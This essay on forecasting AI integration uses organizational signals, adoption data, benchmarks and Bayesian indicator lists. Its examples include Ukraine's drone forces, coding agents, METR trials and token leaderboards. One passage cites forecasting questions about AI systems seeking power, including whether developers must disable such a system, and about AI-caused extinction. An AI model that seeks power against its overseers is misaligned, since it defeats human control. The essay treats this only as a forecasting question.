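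Staffing could answer the question better than the budget. When each drone needs its own pilot, launching ten times as many at once takes ten times as many pilots, but one person can supervise a group of drones if software steers them. If a unit's 100 operators went from flying 100 drones to supervising 1,000, the unit would depend on AI, because 900 of its drones would be useless without the software. Forecasters should therefore watch the number of drones per operator in published unit structures and exercises, although drones that fly preset routes would also raise it.

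Two provisions in the Senate committee's policy bill concern AI more directly. One would write into law the Pentagon's process for reviewing autonomous weapons, including standards for human judgment and a central collection of incident reports. The other would require the Pentagon to assess whether using AI is eroding essential military skills. This assessment comes close to a test for integration, because people who have lost the skill to do a task by hand can't simply go back to it if the software is removed. A finding of serious losses would be strong evidence that daily work had changed.

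### Ukraine formed its drone force after the drones had proved themselves

Ukraine took the steps in almost the opposite order. Volunteers and frontline units had used cheap drones on a large scale since 2022, and President Volodymyr Zelensky had already promised a million drones for 2024 when he ordered the creation of a separate branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, in February of that year. The new branch was a late sign of what drones could do, though still an early one for other countries, since Hegseth announced the American command more than two and a half years later.

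War also discourages ceremonial reorganization, because a unit that exists for show loses people and ground. Robert Brovdi, who took command of the branch in June 2025 after leading one of the best-known drone units, has said that it makes up about 2 percent of the armed forces and accounts for around a third of the targets they destroy. Commanders have reasons to exaggerate, and other units help to find those targets. But even if the true share were 10 percent, it would be five times the branch's share of personnel. Brovdi's promotion also suggests that the reorganization is more than ceremonial, since Ukraine chose a leader who had made his name in drone warfare.

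Ukraine also changed how drone units get equipment. Under a points system, units submit video of their strikes, officials check it, and the units spend the points they earn on drones and other equipment from an online market. Equipment now goes partly to the units that get results, and those units choose what to buy. Few armies have changed who makes such decisions as much. The system can also lead units to favor strikes that earn points, such as those that are easy to film, over less visible work.

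In 2024 Ukraine had reorganized around drones but not yet around AI. In a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar estimated that Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, out of nearly two million drones in all, or around 0.5 percent. She also reported that AI guidance in the last part of the flight, when jamming often cuts the pilot's link, could raise the hit rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. A gain that large gives Ukraine a strong reason to buy more, so the share has probably risen a lot since then.

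### China shows its structure but not its practice

In April 2024 China dissolved its Strategic Support Force, which had handled space, cyber and electronic warfare since the end of 2015. It created an Information Support Force to run the military's networks, and put it and the space and cyber forces directly under the Central Military Commission, the country's top military body. Chinese strategists expect future wars to be "intelligentized", meaning that AI will be used throughout weapons and command. Such wars would need reliable networks and shared data, so the new force looks like a complementary investment, similar to the wiring that factories once installed to use electric power.

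That interpretation could easily be wrong. China may have dissolved the old force because it worked badly, or because leaders wanted closer control over it. *Planned Obsolescence* (2024), a Jamestown Foundation article by Joe McReynolds and John Costello, argued that the force was probably always transitional. Better networks would also help an army that used no AI. All of these explanations fit the same organization chart, so we can't tell from the chart which is right.

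Outsiders know much less about the later steps. China's legislature doesn't publicly debate the budgets of individual military offices, and its armed forces have not fought a major war since 1979. Purchasing notices reveal a little more. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found 2,857 contract awards for military AI in notices from 2023 and 2024, which presumably omit the most secret contracts. The awards show that China is buying AI from a wide range of suppliers, but not which units use it or what happens when it fails.

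A forecaster should therefore give the Chinese reorganization less weight than Ukraine's, both as evidence for AI adoption and as evidence against it. China could keep exercises with AI secret, so the absence of visible ones is weak evidence that it isn't holding them. Repeated reports that ordinary units were training with fewer staff officers, or with more drones per operator, would be stronger evidence of adoption than the creation of another new force.

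### Chief AI officers

The White House has required American civilian agencies to reorganize for AI. In March 2024 the White House Office of Management and Budget gave agencies 60 days to name a chief AI officer. A few had already done so by choice, including the Department of Health and Human Services in 2021.

A hypothetical example shows how a mandate can make the post useless as evidence. Suppose that 6 of 24 agencies are going to redesign their work around AI. Four of those 6 create the post by choice, as do 3 of the other 18. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the post is useful evidence that an agency will redesign its work. If the White House then requires all 24 agencies to have the post, the ratio falls to 1, and the post no longer helps predict which agencies will do so.

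Forecasters could learn something about the White House from the order, and the job itself can still vary. Many agencies gave the title to their chief information officer or chief data officer, which the rules allowed. In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced the memorandum but kept the post, and recast the officers as advocates for adopting AI. A count of officers would not have shown this change. Their staff, budgets and use of their powers are more informative. For instance, they can exempt a particular high-impact use of AI from the required safeguards, so a record of which exemptions they grant and refuse would show whether they make real decisions.

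Agencies must also publish inventories of how they use AI. The government-wide inventory had more than 1,700 entries when it came out in December 2024, and the 2025 edition had roughly 3,600. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed 11 agencies in a July 2025 report. Their entries rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and their generative AI entries rose from 32 to 282.

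Some of this growth is surely real, but a chatbot for 50,000 employees and a script that sorts one office's mail each count as one entry. In December 2023 the GAO also reported that 15 of the 20 agencies with inventories had given incomplete or inaccurate data. Two months later it found that the Department of Homeland Security had listed two AI systems for cybersecurity, one of which was not AI. Agencies have since had more practice and more detailed instructions, so the newer inventories are probably better. They still leave out the Pentagon's uses, which may be the most important in the government.

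The inventories would be more useful for following individual systems than for counting them. A system's move from pilot to routine operation is a step toward integration, particularly if the agency stops using the old procedure.

Mandates can have real consequences. Some officers lost their commands under the 1926 act on carrier command, whereas nobody lost much under the order to appoint chief AI officers.

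Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Reuters reported the deadline in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The commitments are formally voluntary, but a shared deadline from the White House works much like an order, so six new teams in one month would reflect one government decision more than six company decisions. Some of the companies already had people working on safety and may only need to give them a new title. The minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until 31 January, a month after the teams. A team would be informative if it delayed a product that its company was ready to sell.

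## Checking reorganization against compute and benchmarks

In software development, where AI agents spread early and fast, reorganization came after AI had improved and programmers had adopted it. AI capabilities began to improve faster in 2024, programmers started handing whole tasks to agents in early 2025, and the largest reorganizations, such as Block's and Meta's, followed in 2026. Benchmarks are therefore a better guide than org charts to when AI will be able to do a job. It is less clear whether reorganization comes before a rise in what companies produce. Researchers who looked for that rise at 718 companies had not found it by March 2026.

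### How to test which series leads

A lead-lag test starts with an outcome that someone can date, such as the month when a software company begins finishing more projects per engineer. The forecaster then dates each candidate sign from the day outsiders could see it, and measures the intervals between turning points. If both series have monthly figures, the forecaster can also correlate them at different delays:

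r(k) = correlation between the sign in month t − k and the outcome in month t

If r(k) is highest when k is 9, the indicator tends to lead by nine months. The calculation should use monthly changes instead of levels, because almost any two series that rise steadily will correlate at every delay.

Searching for the best sign this way produces false discoveries. Suppose a forecaster tries 20 signs at 12 delays each, and each of the 240 combinations has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. About 12 will pass even if none of the signs has any value. The forecaster therefore has to test the winner on cases not used to choose it, for example by choosing a sign with data from software companies and testing it on insurers.

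AI offers few cases for either step. Coding agents have been in wide use for less than two years, too short a time to reveal a five-to-seven-year lead like the one for computers. Organizations also react to the same events, so they are not all independent cases. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) searched 128,018 projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, for traces of coding agents. Several large organizations adopted agents in the same few months as everyone else, after the same product releases.

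Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared early adopters of AI coding tools with late adopters and non-adopters. They argue that legal approval, security checks and pilots caused much of the difference in timing, so the early adopters were not simply the fastest-growing companies. If they are right, the differences in timing help a little, because the companies are partly separate cases, though all of them involve coding.

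### The software timeline

| When | What changed | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | US job postings for software developers peak | Hiring |
| June 2022 | GitHub launches Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types | Tool release |
| Early 2023 | Junior employment starts falling at companies that adopt generative AI, relative to others | Hiring |
| Mid to late 2024 | AI capabilities begin improving about twice as fast | Benchmarks |
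| Late February 2025 | Claude Code and Copilot's agent mode come out, and agents spread faster | Use |
| Mid-2025 | The number of new apps begins to rise | Output |
| October 2025 | Meta encourages teams to copy its small "tech pods" | Structure |
| February 2026 | Block cuts its staff by more than 40 percent | Structure |
| April 2026 | New iPhone apps reach about 100,000 a month | Output |

Benchmarks show fairly clearly that AI models are improving quickly. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix 500 real problems from open-source software. Anthropic's best model solved 49 percent of them in October 2024 and about 81 percent in November 2025. METR tracks a broader measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. *METR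 Time Horizons* reports a newer estimate of about 3.5 months for recent models, or growth of roughly ten times a year instead of three. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also dates an acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, though one of its four measures shows none.

Use followed about half a year later. According to Robbes and colleagues, agents began spreading faster at the end of February 2025 and faster still in mid-May, slowed in the fall, and picked up sharply at the start of 2026. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimated that 15 to 19 percent of GitHub projects showed traces of agents by mid-October 2025, and Robbes and colleagues put the share at 22 to 29 percent by February 2026. They link the latest rise to models released in late 2025, so this time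 use seems to have followed capability within weeks. Programmers already had the tools and only had to switch models. By June 2026, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found agents nearly everywhere in its sample of new projects.

Hiring seems to contradict this order, because job postings for American software developers were already falling when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, before AI could do much programming. Interest rates were rising at the time, and technology companies were ending their pandemic hiring boom. A forecaster who ran a lead-lag test on these postings would find a long lead over AI progress, but it would be mostly a coincidence. No comparable series exists for team structure, only individual cases with known dates, such as Meta and Block.

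### METR's developer trials

Researchers have found it harder to measure how much AI speeds up programmers than how many of them use it. From February to June 2025, METR ran a randomized trial in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. Tasks took 19 percent longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The developers thought AI was saving them time, and overestimated its benefit by about 40 percentage points. People still cite this result, but it describes tools from early 2025.

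In February, METR (2026) published an update based on a second trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial now took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and the new recruits 4 percent less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also made recruitment harder.

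The refusals may be more useful to a forecaster than the estimates. A developer who turns down paid work on his own project to avoid coding without AI is getting close to integration. His refusal doesn't prove that AI makes him faster, since the developers in the first trial were mistaken about whether it made them faster.

METR has since tried other methods. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier overestimates, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, avoided the refusals by giving everyone AI. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those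 with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. This is evidence that newer models help more on one task, but the pilot didn't measure how much either model helps compared with no AI.

### From more code to more software

AI tools have so far increased the amount of code written much more than the amount of finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through three generations of AI tools. Together the tools raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180 percent, the number of projects by 50 percent and the number of releases by 30 percent. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the stores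 they studied.

Chen and Stratton found even less change inside companies. After a company adopted agents, its engineers produced 20 to 30 percent more code, depending on the measure, but the company did not finish significantly more work. The estimates rule out an increase in finished work above 12 percent and a fall in total employment of more than 2.9 percent. Code review had become the bottleneck, because reviews took longer and more of the submitted changes needed revision. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) summarizes survey data from Google's DORA research program that show a similar problem: organizations that use more AI deliver software faster but less reliably.

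Demirer and colleagues model software production as a chain of stages, each of which combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If AI multiplies output at one stage by *A* and human effort at the next stage stays the same, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

θ measures how much a stage depends on the one before it, and σ measures how easily extra material from that earlier stage can replace human effort. They estimate θ at about 0.75 and σ at about 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. With those values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise output by only 59 percent at the next stage and 32 percent at the stage after that. They call the estimates suggestive, and newer agents already do some of the later stages themselves.

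If the model is roughly right, companies will need to change how they review and approve code before they get most of the benefit from AI. To test this, a forecaster could compare two groups of companies that use AI equally, one that lets agents deploy routine code changes without a person's approval and one that keeps the old review rules. If only the first group finishes more projects some months later, reorganization will have passed a lead-lag test. Chen and Stratton's data might support such a test because they cover staffing, calendars, code and finished work.

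The new apps are an exception to the hypothesis that reorganization comes before output. Many probably come from individuals and tiny teams, who have almost nothing to reorganize.

### The case for compute, benchmarks and usage logs

A company can announce an AI division quickly, but a data center takes land, power contracts and billions of dollars. Construction also starts years before the computers run, which gives advance warning that an org chart does not. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a forum comment, used building schedules to predict that training compute would keep growing until 2026, when companies would finish one-gigawatt sites such as OpenAI's in Abilene, Texas. But compute data can fail to show an acceleration in AI progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR, in its assessment of Anthropic, is confident that faster growth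 in training compute does not explain why the company's models are improving faster.

Benchmarks are available as soon as a model comes out, long before most companies decide what to do with it. Their main weakness is that models become too capable for them to measure. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

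Usage logs are the strongest alternative to organizational signs, because they can show integration almost as it happens. Demirer and colleagues found that Claude Code alone had signed or written more than 5 percent of public GitHub commits by early 2026, which certainly undercounts all AI-assisted work. Logs also show how extensively a project uses agents. Among projects where Robbes and colleagues found commits by agents, the median share of such commits was only about 7 percent, although agents took part in most commits at some projects. A forecaster with such figures for every company would need job advertisements and announcements much less.

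Companies keep most of their AI usage logs private, and programmers can switch off the traces that agents leave in public code. Heavy use can also come with small gains. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), published in *Science*, estimated that AI wrote 29 percent of Python functions in the United States and had raised programmers' output by 3.6 percent. A layoff or a new approval rule can show whether a company has kept enough people to do the work without AI, which logs cannot, and it also shows that managers were willing to risk something on the technology.

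### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining loss could give an earlier warning than benchmarks because a lab can calculate it before training a model to do useful tasks. It measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, tested on OpenAI's own code, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). A METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, loss fell more between February and November than in the previous four years.

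This apparently dramatic sign of technical acceleration may have a more ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the break partly reflects a backlog being cleared, much as David and Wright suspect happened in American factories after the First World War. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks the data should make people more confident that progress is accelerating. He also points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because OpenAI's progress in that period came mostly from later stages of training.

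In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains that loss leaves out those later stages. It therefore did not show the acceleration that benchmarks showed in 2024. The disagreement reversed in 2026, when OpenAI's loss showed a break that two indexes of model capability did not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR researchers suggested on 5 December that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs, but only as a hypothesis. Either the loss figures are an early sign of gains still to come, or they are a poor guide to what models can do.

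Outsiders also learned of the February break in loss nine months after it happened. OpenAI had already published figures in September on its researchers' use of agents, so the public saw the change in working habits first.

The order is easier to work out at Anthropic, where the acceleration in model improvement seems to have begun before the company handed much of its work to agents. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous thread begun in 2024, observes that OpenAI's models and Anthropic's each had one acceleration of about twofold, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with the first, because they weren't good enough yet, so large-scale reinforcement learning may have caused both, arriving later at Anthropic. In February 2026, after Anthropic's models had begun to improve faster, Claude led less than 1 percent of the company's research and engineering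 work. METR thinks AI assistance explains most of the current speedup but that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

### When capability is secret

Outsiders can't use benchmarks and loss curves that nobody publishes. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked through foreign journals for reactions to his discovery that uranium can split spontaneously. He found none and noticed that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He inferred that the United States was secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet program.

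Flerov was right, and his evidence was organizational. American physicists had changed who could approve a paper on fission, which is a change in decision rights. They began withholding papers in 1940, mainly to keep them from Germany, more than a year before the United States committed to building a bomb. There was thus an advance signal in the physics journals, although Hundley counted the bomb among the rare military revolutions without one. Stalin also had earlier reports from Soviet spies on British research.

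Silence was good evidence in 1942 because a whole group of scientists in an exciting field had little other reason to all stop publishing at the same time. Competition gives AI companies an obvious reason to keep quiet. Anthropic, for instance, told METR that its redactions were aimed at information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That suggests Anthropic believes it has methods worth hiding, but it doesn't show how far ahead those methods put the company. If several companies suddenly stopped publishing on a subject they had covered for years, that would be much closer to what Flerov saw.

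### Which sign moves first

Data-center construction can begin before any of the outcomes below, but it gives little idea of which organizations will benefit. The table therefore lists signs closer to each outcome.

| Outcome | Likely to move first | Where reorganization fits | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster progress at AI labs | Capability results inside the lab, though outsiders may see agent use first | After the first acceleration, perhaps before a larger one | Weak to moderate: two labs, with rival explanations |
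| Higher productivity at companies | Benchmarks, then usage logs | After use, and probably before most of the gain in output | Moderate that benchmarks and use come first; weak that reorganization leads output |
| Greater military power | In peacetime, new units and promotion paths; in wartime, use in battle | Often first in peacetime, but after use in Ukraine | Weak: a few cases with known results |

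## Turning the signs into a probability

A forecaster may be sure that redesigned workflows are better evidence of integration than a new AI division, but still not know whether the chance of integration is 30 percent or 60 percent. American intelligence analysts had a similar problem during the Cold War, when they had to judge from troop movements and canceled trips whether another country was about to attack. They drew up lists of signs in advance and reviewed them on a schedule, a practice called indications and warning. Cynthia Grabo did this work for about thirty years, and *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002) is a shortened version of the classified textbook she wrote about it in the early 1970s.

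A forecaster can combine such a list with Bayes' rule, which gives the change in a probability that a piece of evidence justifies. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Write down the outcome, the deadline and the source that will settle whether it happened.
2. Set a starting probability from comparable cases.
3. List the signs to watch and where each would become visible.
4. Estimate each sign's likelihood ratio.
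5. Reduce the ratios of signs that overlap.
6. Check the whole list on fixed dates and update the probability.
7. Keep every dated forecast and score it at the deadline.

### Choosing the outcome and the signs

"Insurance integrates AI" is too vague to score. A forecaster could instead predict that by the end of 2028, insurers with at least half of the industry's employees will report that they would have to redesign recurring work if they lost their AI tools. The Census Bureau doesn't ask this, so the forecast would also have to name a survey that does. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) turns a much vaguer fear, that AI systems will seek power, into checkable questions. One is whether, by 2050, developers will have to try to disable or destroy a power-seeking system at a cost of more than $5 million.

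Grabo's colleagues compiled their lists from logic, history, a country's military doctrine, and its behavior in recent crises. For an insurer, logic is a reason to watch who may approve a payment, and Travelers' record is a reason to watch for merged call centers. Grabo warned that even a major mobilization produces only a small fraction of the items on a list, and that analysts detect fewer still, so the number of signs observed is a poor guide to whether war is coming. She thought the most important thing about a sign was how rarely it occurs when no war follows. Pherson Associates (2012), a firm that trains analysts, included this in its definition of an indicator as a set of observable events that would be "very unlikely without" the outcome.

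But a sign can also be too rare to be worth watching. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 24 people, wrote 75 questions, and asked eight skilled forecasters how much each answer would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They ranked the questions by the expected size of that change, which takes into account the chance that the event never happens. The best question scored 6.3 percent of the maximum possible value, the fifth best scored 1.4 percent, and popular AI questions from forecasting websites all scored below 0.3 percent. Organizational signs should score higher, because extinction by 2100 is a far more remote outcome than integration within two years, but most items on any list will probably still change the forecast very little.

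### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An industry has a 20 percent chance of reaching integration within two years. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the starting odds are 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. Redesigned workflows appear in 60 percent of industries that reach integration in that time and in 20 percent of those that don't. The sign is three times as common in the first group, so its likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 20, or 3.

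Written in odds, as in the University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule*, the update is one multiplication:

new odds = likelihood ratio × old odds

The odds rise to 0.75. To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves: 0.75 ÷ 1.75 is 43 percent.

Firms in the industry then start advertising for AI integrators. This sign has a likelihood ratio of 2 on its own.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability |
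|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 0.25 | 20% |
| Redesigned workflows | 3 | 0.75 | 43% |
| Workflows and advertisements, if independent | 3 × 2 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Workflows and advertisements, if they overlap | 3 × 1.2 | 0.9 | 47% |

A company that redesigns its workflows often hires someone to do it, so job advertisements add little once the forecaster knows about the workflows. Suppose advertisements appear in 50 percent of all industries that reach integration and 25 percent of those that don't, a ratio of 2. Suppose also that among industries with redesigned workflows, the figures are 72 percent and 60 percent. A forecaster who has already counted the workflows would then use 72 ÷ 60, or 1.2, for the advertisements instead of 2.

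Overlap can distort the estimate much more than this. Five signs with a ratio of 2 each would raise the probability from 20 to 89 percent if they were independent. If all five came from one management fashion, they might count as one sign with a ratio of 2, and the probability would be only 33 percent. Grabo's *Warning Intelligence* calls an extreme form of this "false confirmation", in which the same information arrives from several sources that seem independent but have one origin. Hegseth's new commands for autonomous warfare are a recent example.

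Forecasters will rarely have enough data to calculate an overlap. A rougher method is to group the signs by likely cause and use only the strongest from each group. Grabo recommended listing events in a chronology by the date they happened, not the date someone reported them, because this makes it easier to see which actions began together. A forecaster should record both dates and use the report date to measure lead time.

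### Missing signs and reversals

A missing sign has its own likelihood ratio. Harvard's *Bayes Theorem with Odds and LR's* illustrates this with 100 patients who may have Lyme disease, using different ratios for negative and positive tests. In the invented example, redesigned workflows are missing from 40 percent of industries that reach integration and 80 percent of those that don't. Their absence therefore has a ratio of 0.5, which lowers the industry's probability of integration from 20 to 11 percent.

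That reduction is right only if the sign has had time to appear and the forecaster would have noticed it. Grabo insisted on separating true negative evidence from a lack of information. If the forecaster learns of only half of all redesigns, they will find a redesign in 30 percent of industries that get there and 10 percent of those that don't. Finding nothing then has a ratio of 70 ÷ 90, or 0.78, and the probability falls only to 16 percent. When a company never discloses which payments its software may approve, the ratio is close to 1 and the forecast should not change.

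A reversal is new evidence, so the forecaster shouldn't just delete the sign that it reversed. Suppose that among industries that redesigned their workflows, 10 percent of the ones that eventually reach integration first see many firms go back to their old procedures, compared with 40 percent of the ones that never reach it. The ratio is 0.25, which would cut the 47 percent estimate to 18 percent. That is slightly below where it started, so a failed attempt can be a worse sign than no attempt. Partial reversals deserve much less weight. Klarna's assistant kept handling most of the work after the company began recruiting people again, so a ratio a little below 1 would have been enough.

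### How much depends on the false-alarm rate

The false-alarm rate is usually the number a forecaster knows least about. Here it varies while everything else about the redesigned workflows stays the same:

| False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability if the sign appears | Probability if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12 | 75% | 10% |
| 10% | 6 | 60% | 10% |
| 20% | 3 | 43% | 11% |
| 40% | 1.5 | 27% | 14% |
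| 60% | 1 | 20% | 20% |

The assumed false-alarm rate greatly affects the estimate when the sign appears, but barely affects it when the sign is absent, unless false alarms are very common. So a forecaster who is unsure of that rate can trust the estimate more when the sign is absent than when it appears, as long as the hit rate is about right.

Small samples make this worse. If the 20 percent came from two false alarms in ten industries, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true false-alarm rate would run from about 3 to 56 percent, and the resulting probability would range from 83 down to 21 percent.

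A count of zero is even more misleading. Of the four military reorganizations compared earlier, both successes opened a new path to senior command and neither failure did. Taken literally, these counts give an infinite likelihood ratio, so the next army to open such a path would be certain to succeed. A common correction adds two imaginary cases to each group, one with the sign and one without. The rates become three in four and one in four, giving a ratio of 3, which is more reasonable for a sample of four cases.

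The result also depends on the starting probability. With both signs and the allowance for overlap, a starting probability of 10 percent rises to 29 percent, and one of 30 percent rises to 61 percent. If two sets of comparable cases both look like reasonable sources for the starting probability, the forecaster should run the calculation from each and report the range.

### Publicity and hindsight

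Failed company redesigns are as easy to overlook as failed military innovations. A forecaster who finds only half of the failed redesigns will estimate the false-alarm rate at 10 percent instead of 20, and will forecast 60 percent instead of 43 after the next redesign. One remedy is to pick 50 companies at random before looking at any news about them, then check all of them on each review date.

News can also distort the timing of reviews. After the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, many of the American officials who had been most surprised began to fear an invasion of Romania, despite almost no evidence of a troop buildup on the Romanian border. A regular schedule gives some protection. The CIA's *Monitoring of War Indicators* describes a committee of senior intelligence officers that met weekly in normal times and perhaps daily in a crisis. Companies change more slowly than armies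 on alert, so a quarterly review should be enough, with an extra one after an event like Meta's layoffs. The extra review should cover the whole list, not just the item in the news.

Analysts later applied Bayes' rule to the evidence available before two Cold War surprises. For China's intervention in the Korean War, the method gave odds of 3 to 1 in favor by mid-November 1950, when many officials still thought it wouldn't happen. For the Soviet missiles in Cuba, the odds went from more than 3 to 1 against in mid-September 1962 to even odds about three weeks later, a week before the United States discovered the missiles. Those three weeks of evidence had a combined likelihood ratio of only a little over 3, about the same as the redesigned workflows in the example.

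Grabo was cautious about such results. People who study a crisis afterwards may leave out the irrelevant reports that analysts had to sort through at the time. She also noted that an analyst who finds the resulting odds uncomfortably high can lower the ratios until the answer feels right. A forecaster can prevent this by listing the signs and their ratios before any signs appear. Unexpected signs will still turn up and can be useful, so the forecaster can keep two forecasts, one that uses only the original list and one that includes the additions, and see which scores better.

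### When people know what is being measured

In 2026 several large technology companies tracked how many tokens (the small pieces of text that AI models read and write) each employee used. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Amazon employees ran AI on trivial tasks to climb an internal leaderboard. Amazon had told them that token use would not affect their performance reviews, but several suspected that managers were watching it anyway. A leaderboard built by a Meta employee recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. An outsider could easily have mistaken that figure for evidence of integration. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies soon scrapped the tracking.

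This is an example of Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends "to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", as *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes him. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* distinguishes several ways this can happen. The easiest to handle is a measure that was always only loosely related to the goal, because Bayes' rule already accounts for a weak relationship. It can't account for people changing their behavior after the forecaster has estimated the ratio. If heavy token use once appeared in 60 percent of industries that reached integration and 20 percent of the others, and leaderboards raised those figures to 80 and 70 percent, the true ratio would fall from 3 to 1.14. A forecaster who still used 3 would estimate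 a probability of 43 percent instead of 22.

An expensive sign is trustworthy only when the expense falls on whoever would gain by faking it. The employees who inflated their token counts weren't paying for the tokens. Fortune reports that Uber used up its entire AI budget for 2026 in four months. DORA's *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* adds that token counts measure only what goes into the work. Companies could also flatten their hierarchies or reword their annual reports for show if investors start rewarding those signs. Once a sign becomes a public target, the forecaster should re-estimate its ratio from recent cases or drop it.

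### Keeping score

Forecasters should record probabilities as numbers, because words such as "probable" mean different percentages to different people. Sherman Kent, who worked on American national intelligence estimates, found this disagreement even among close colleagues.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast probabilities and results, where a result counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

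A score means little without something to compare it with. Grabo estimated that things are normal about 95 percent of the time, so an analyst who reported every day that nothing unusual was happening would usually be right without knowing anything. In the invented example, a forecaster who ignored all the signs and always said 20 percent would score 0.16 on average. A forecaster who knew the correct ratio for redesigned workflows and used it perfectly would score 0.14.

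That is a small improvement, and a forecaster would need more than 150 independent forecasts to be reasonably sure it wasn't luck. Following 20 industries for two years will produce only 20 results, and they won't be fully independent. Also scoring shorter-term outcomes, such as whether a company's new structure lasts a year, would show sooner whether the ratios are any good.
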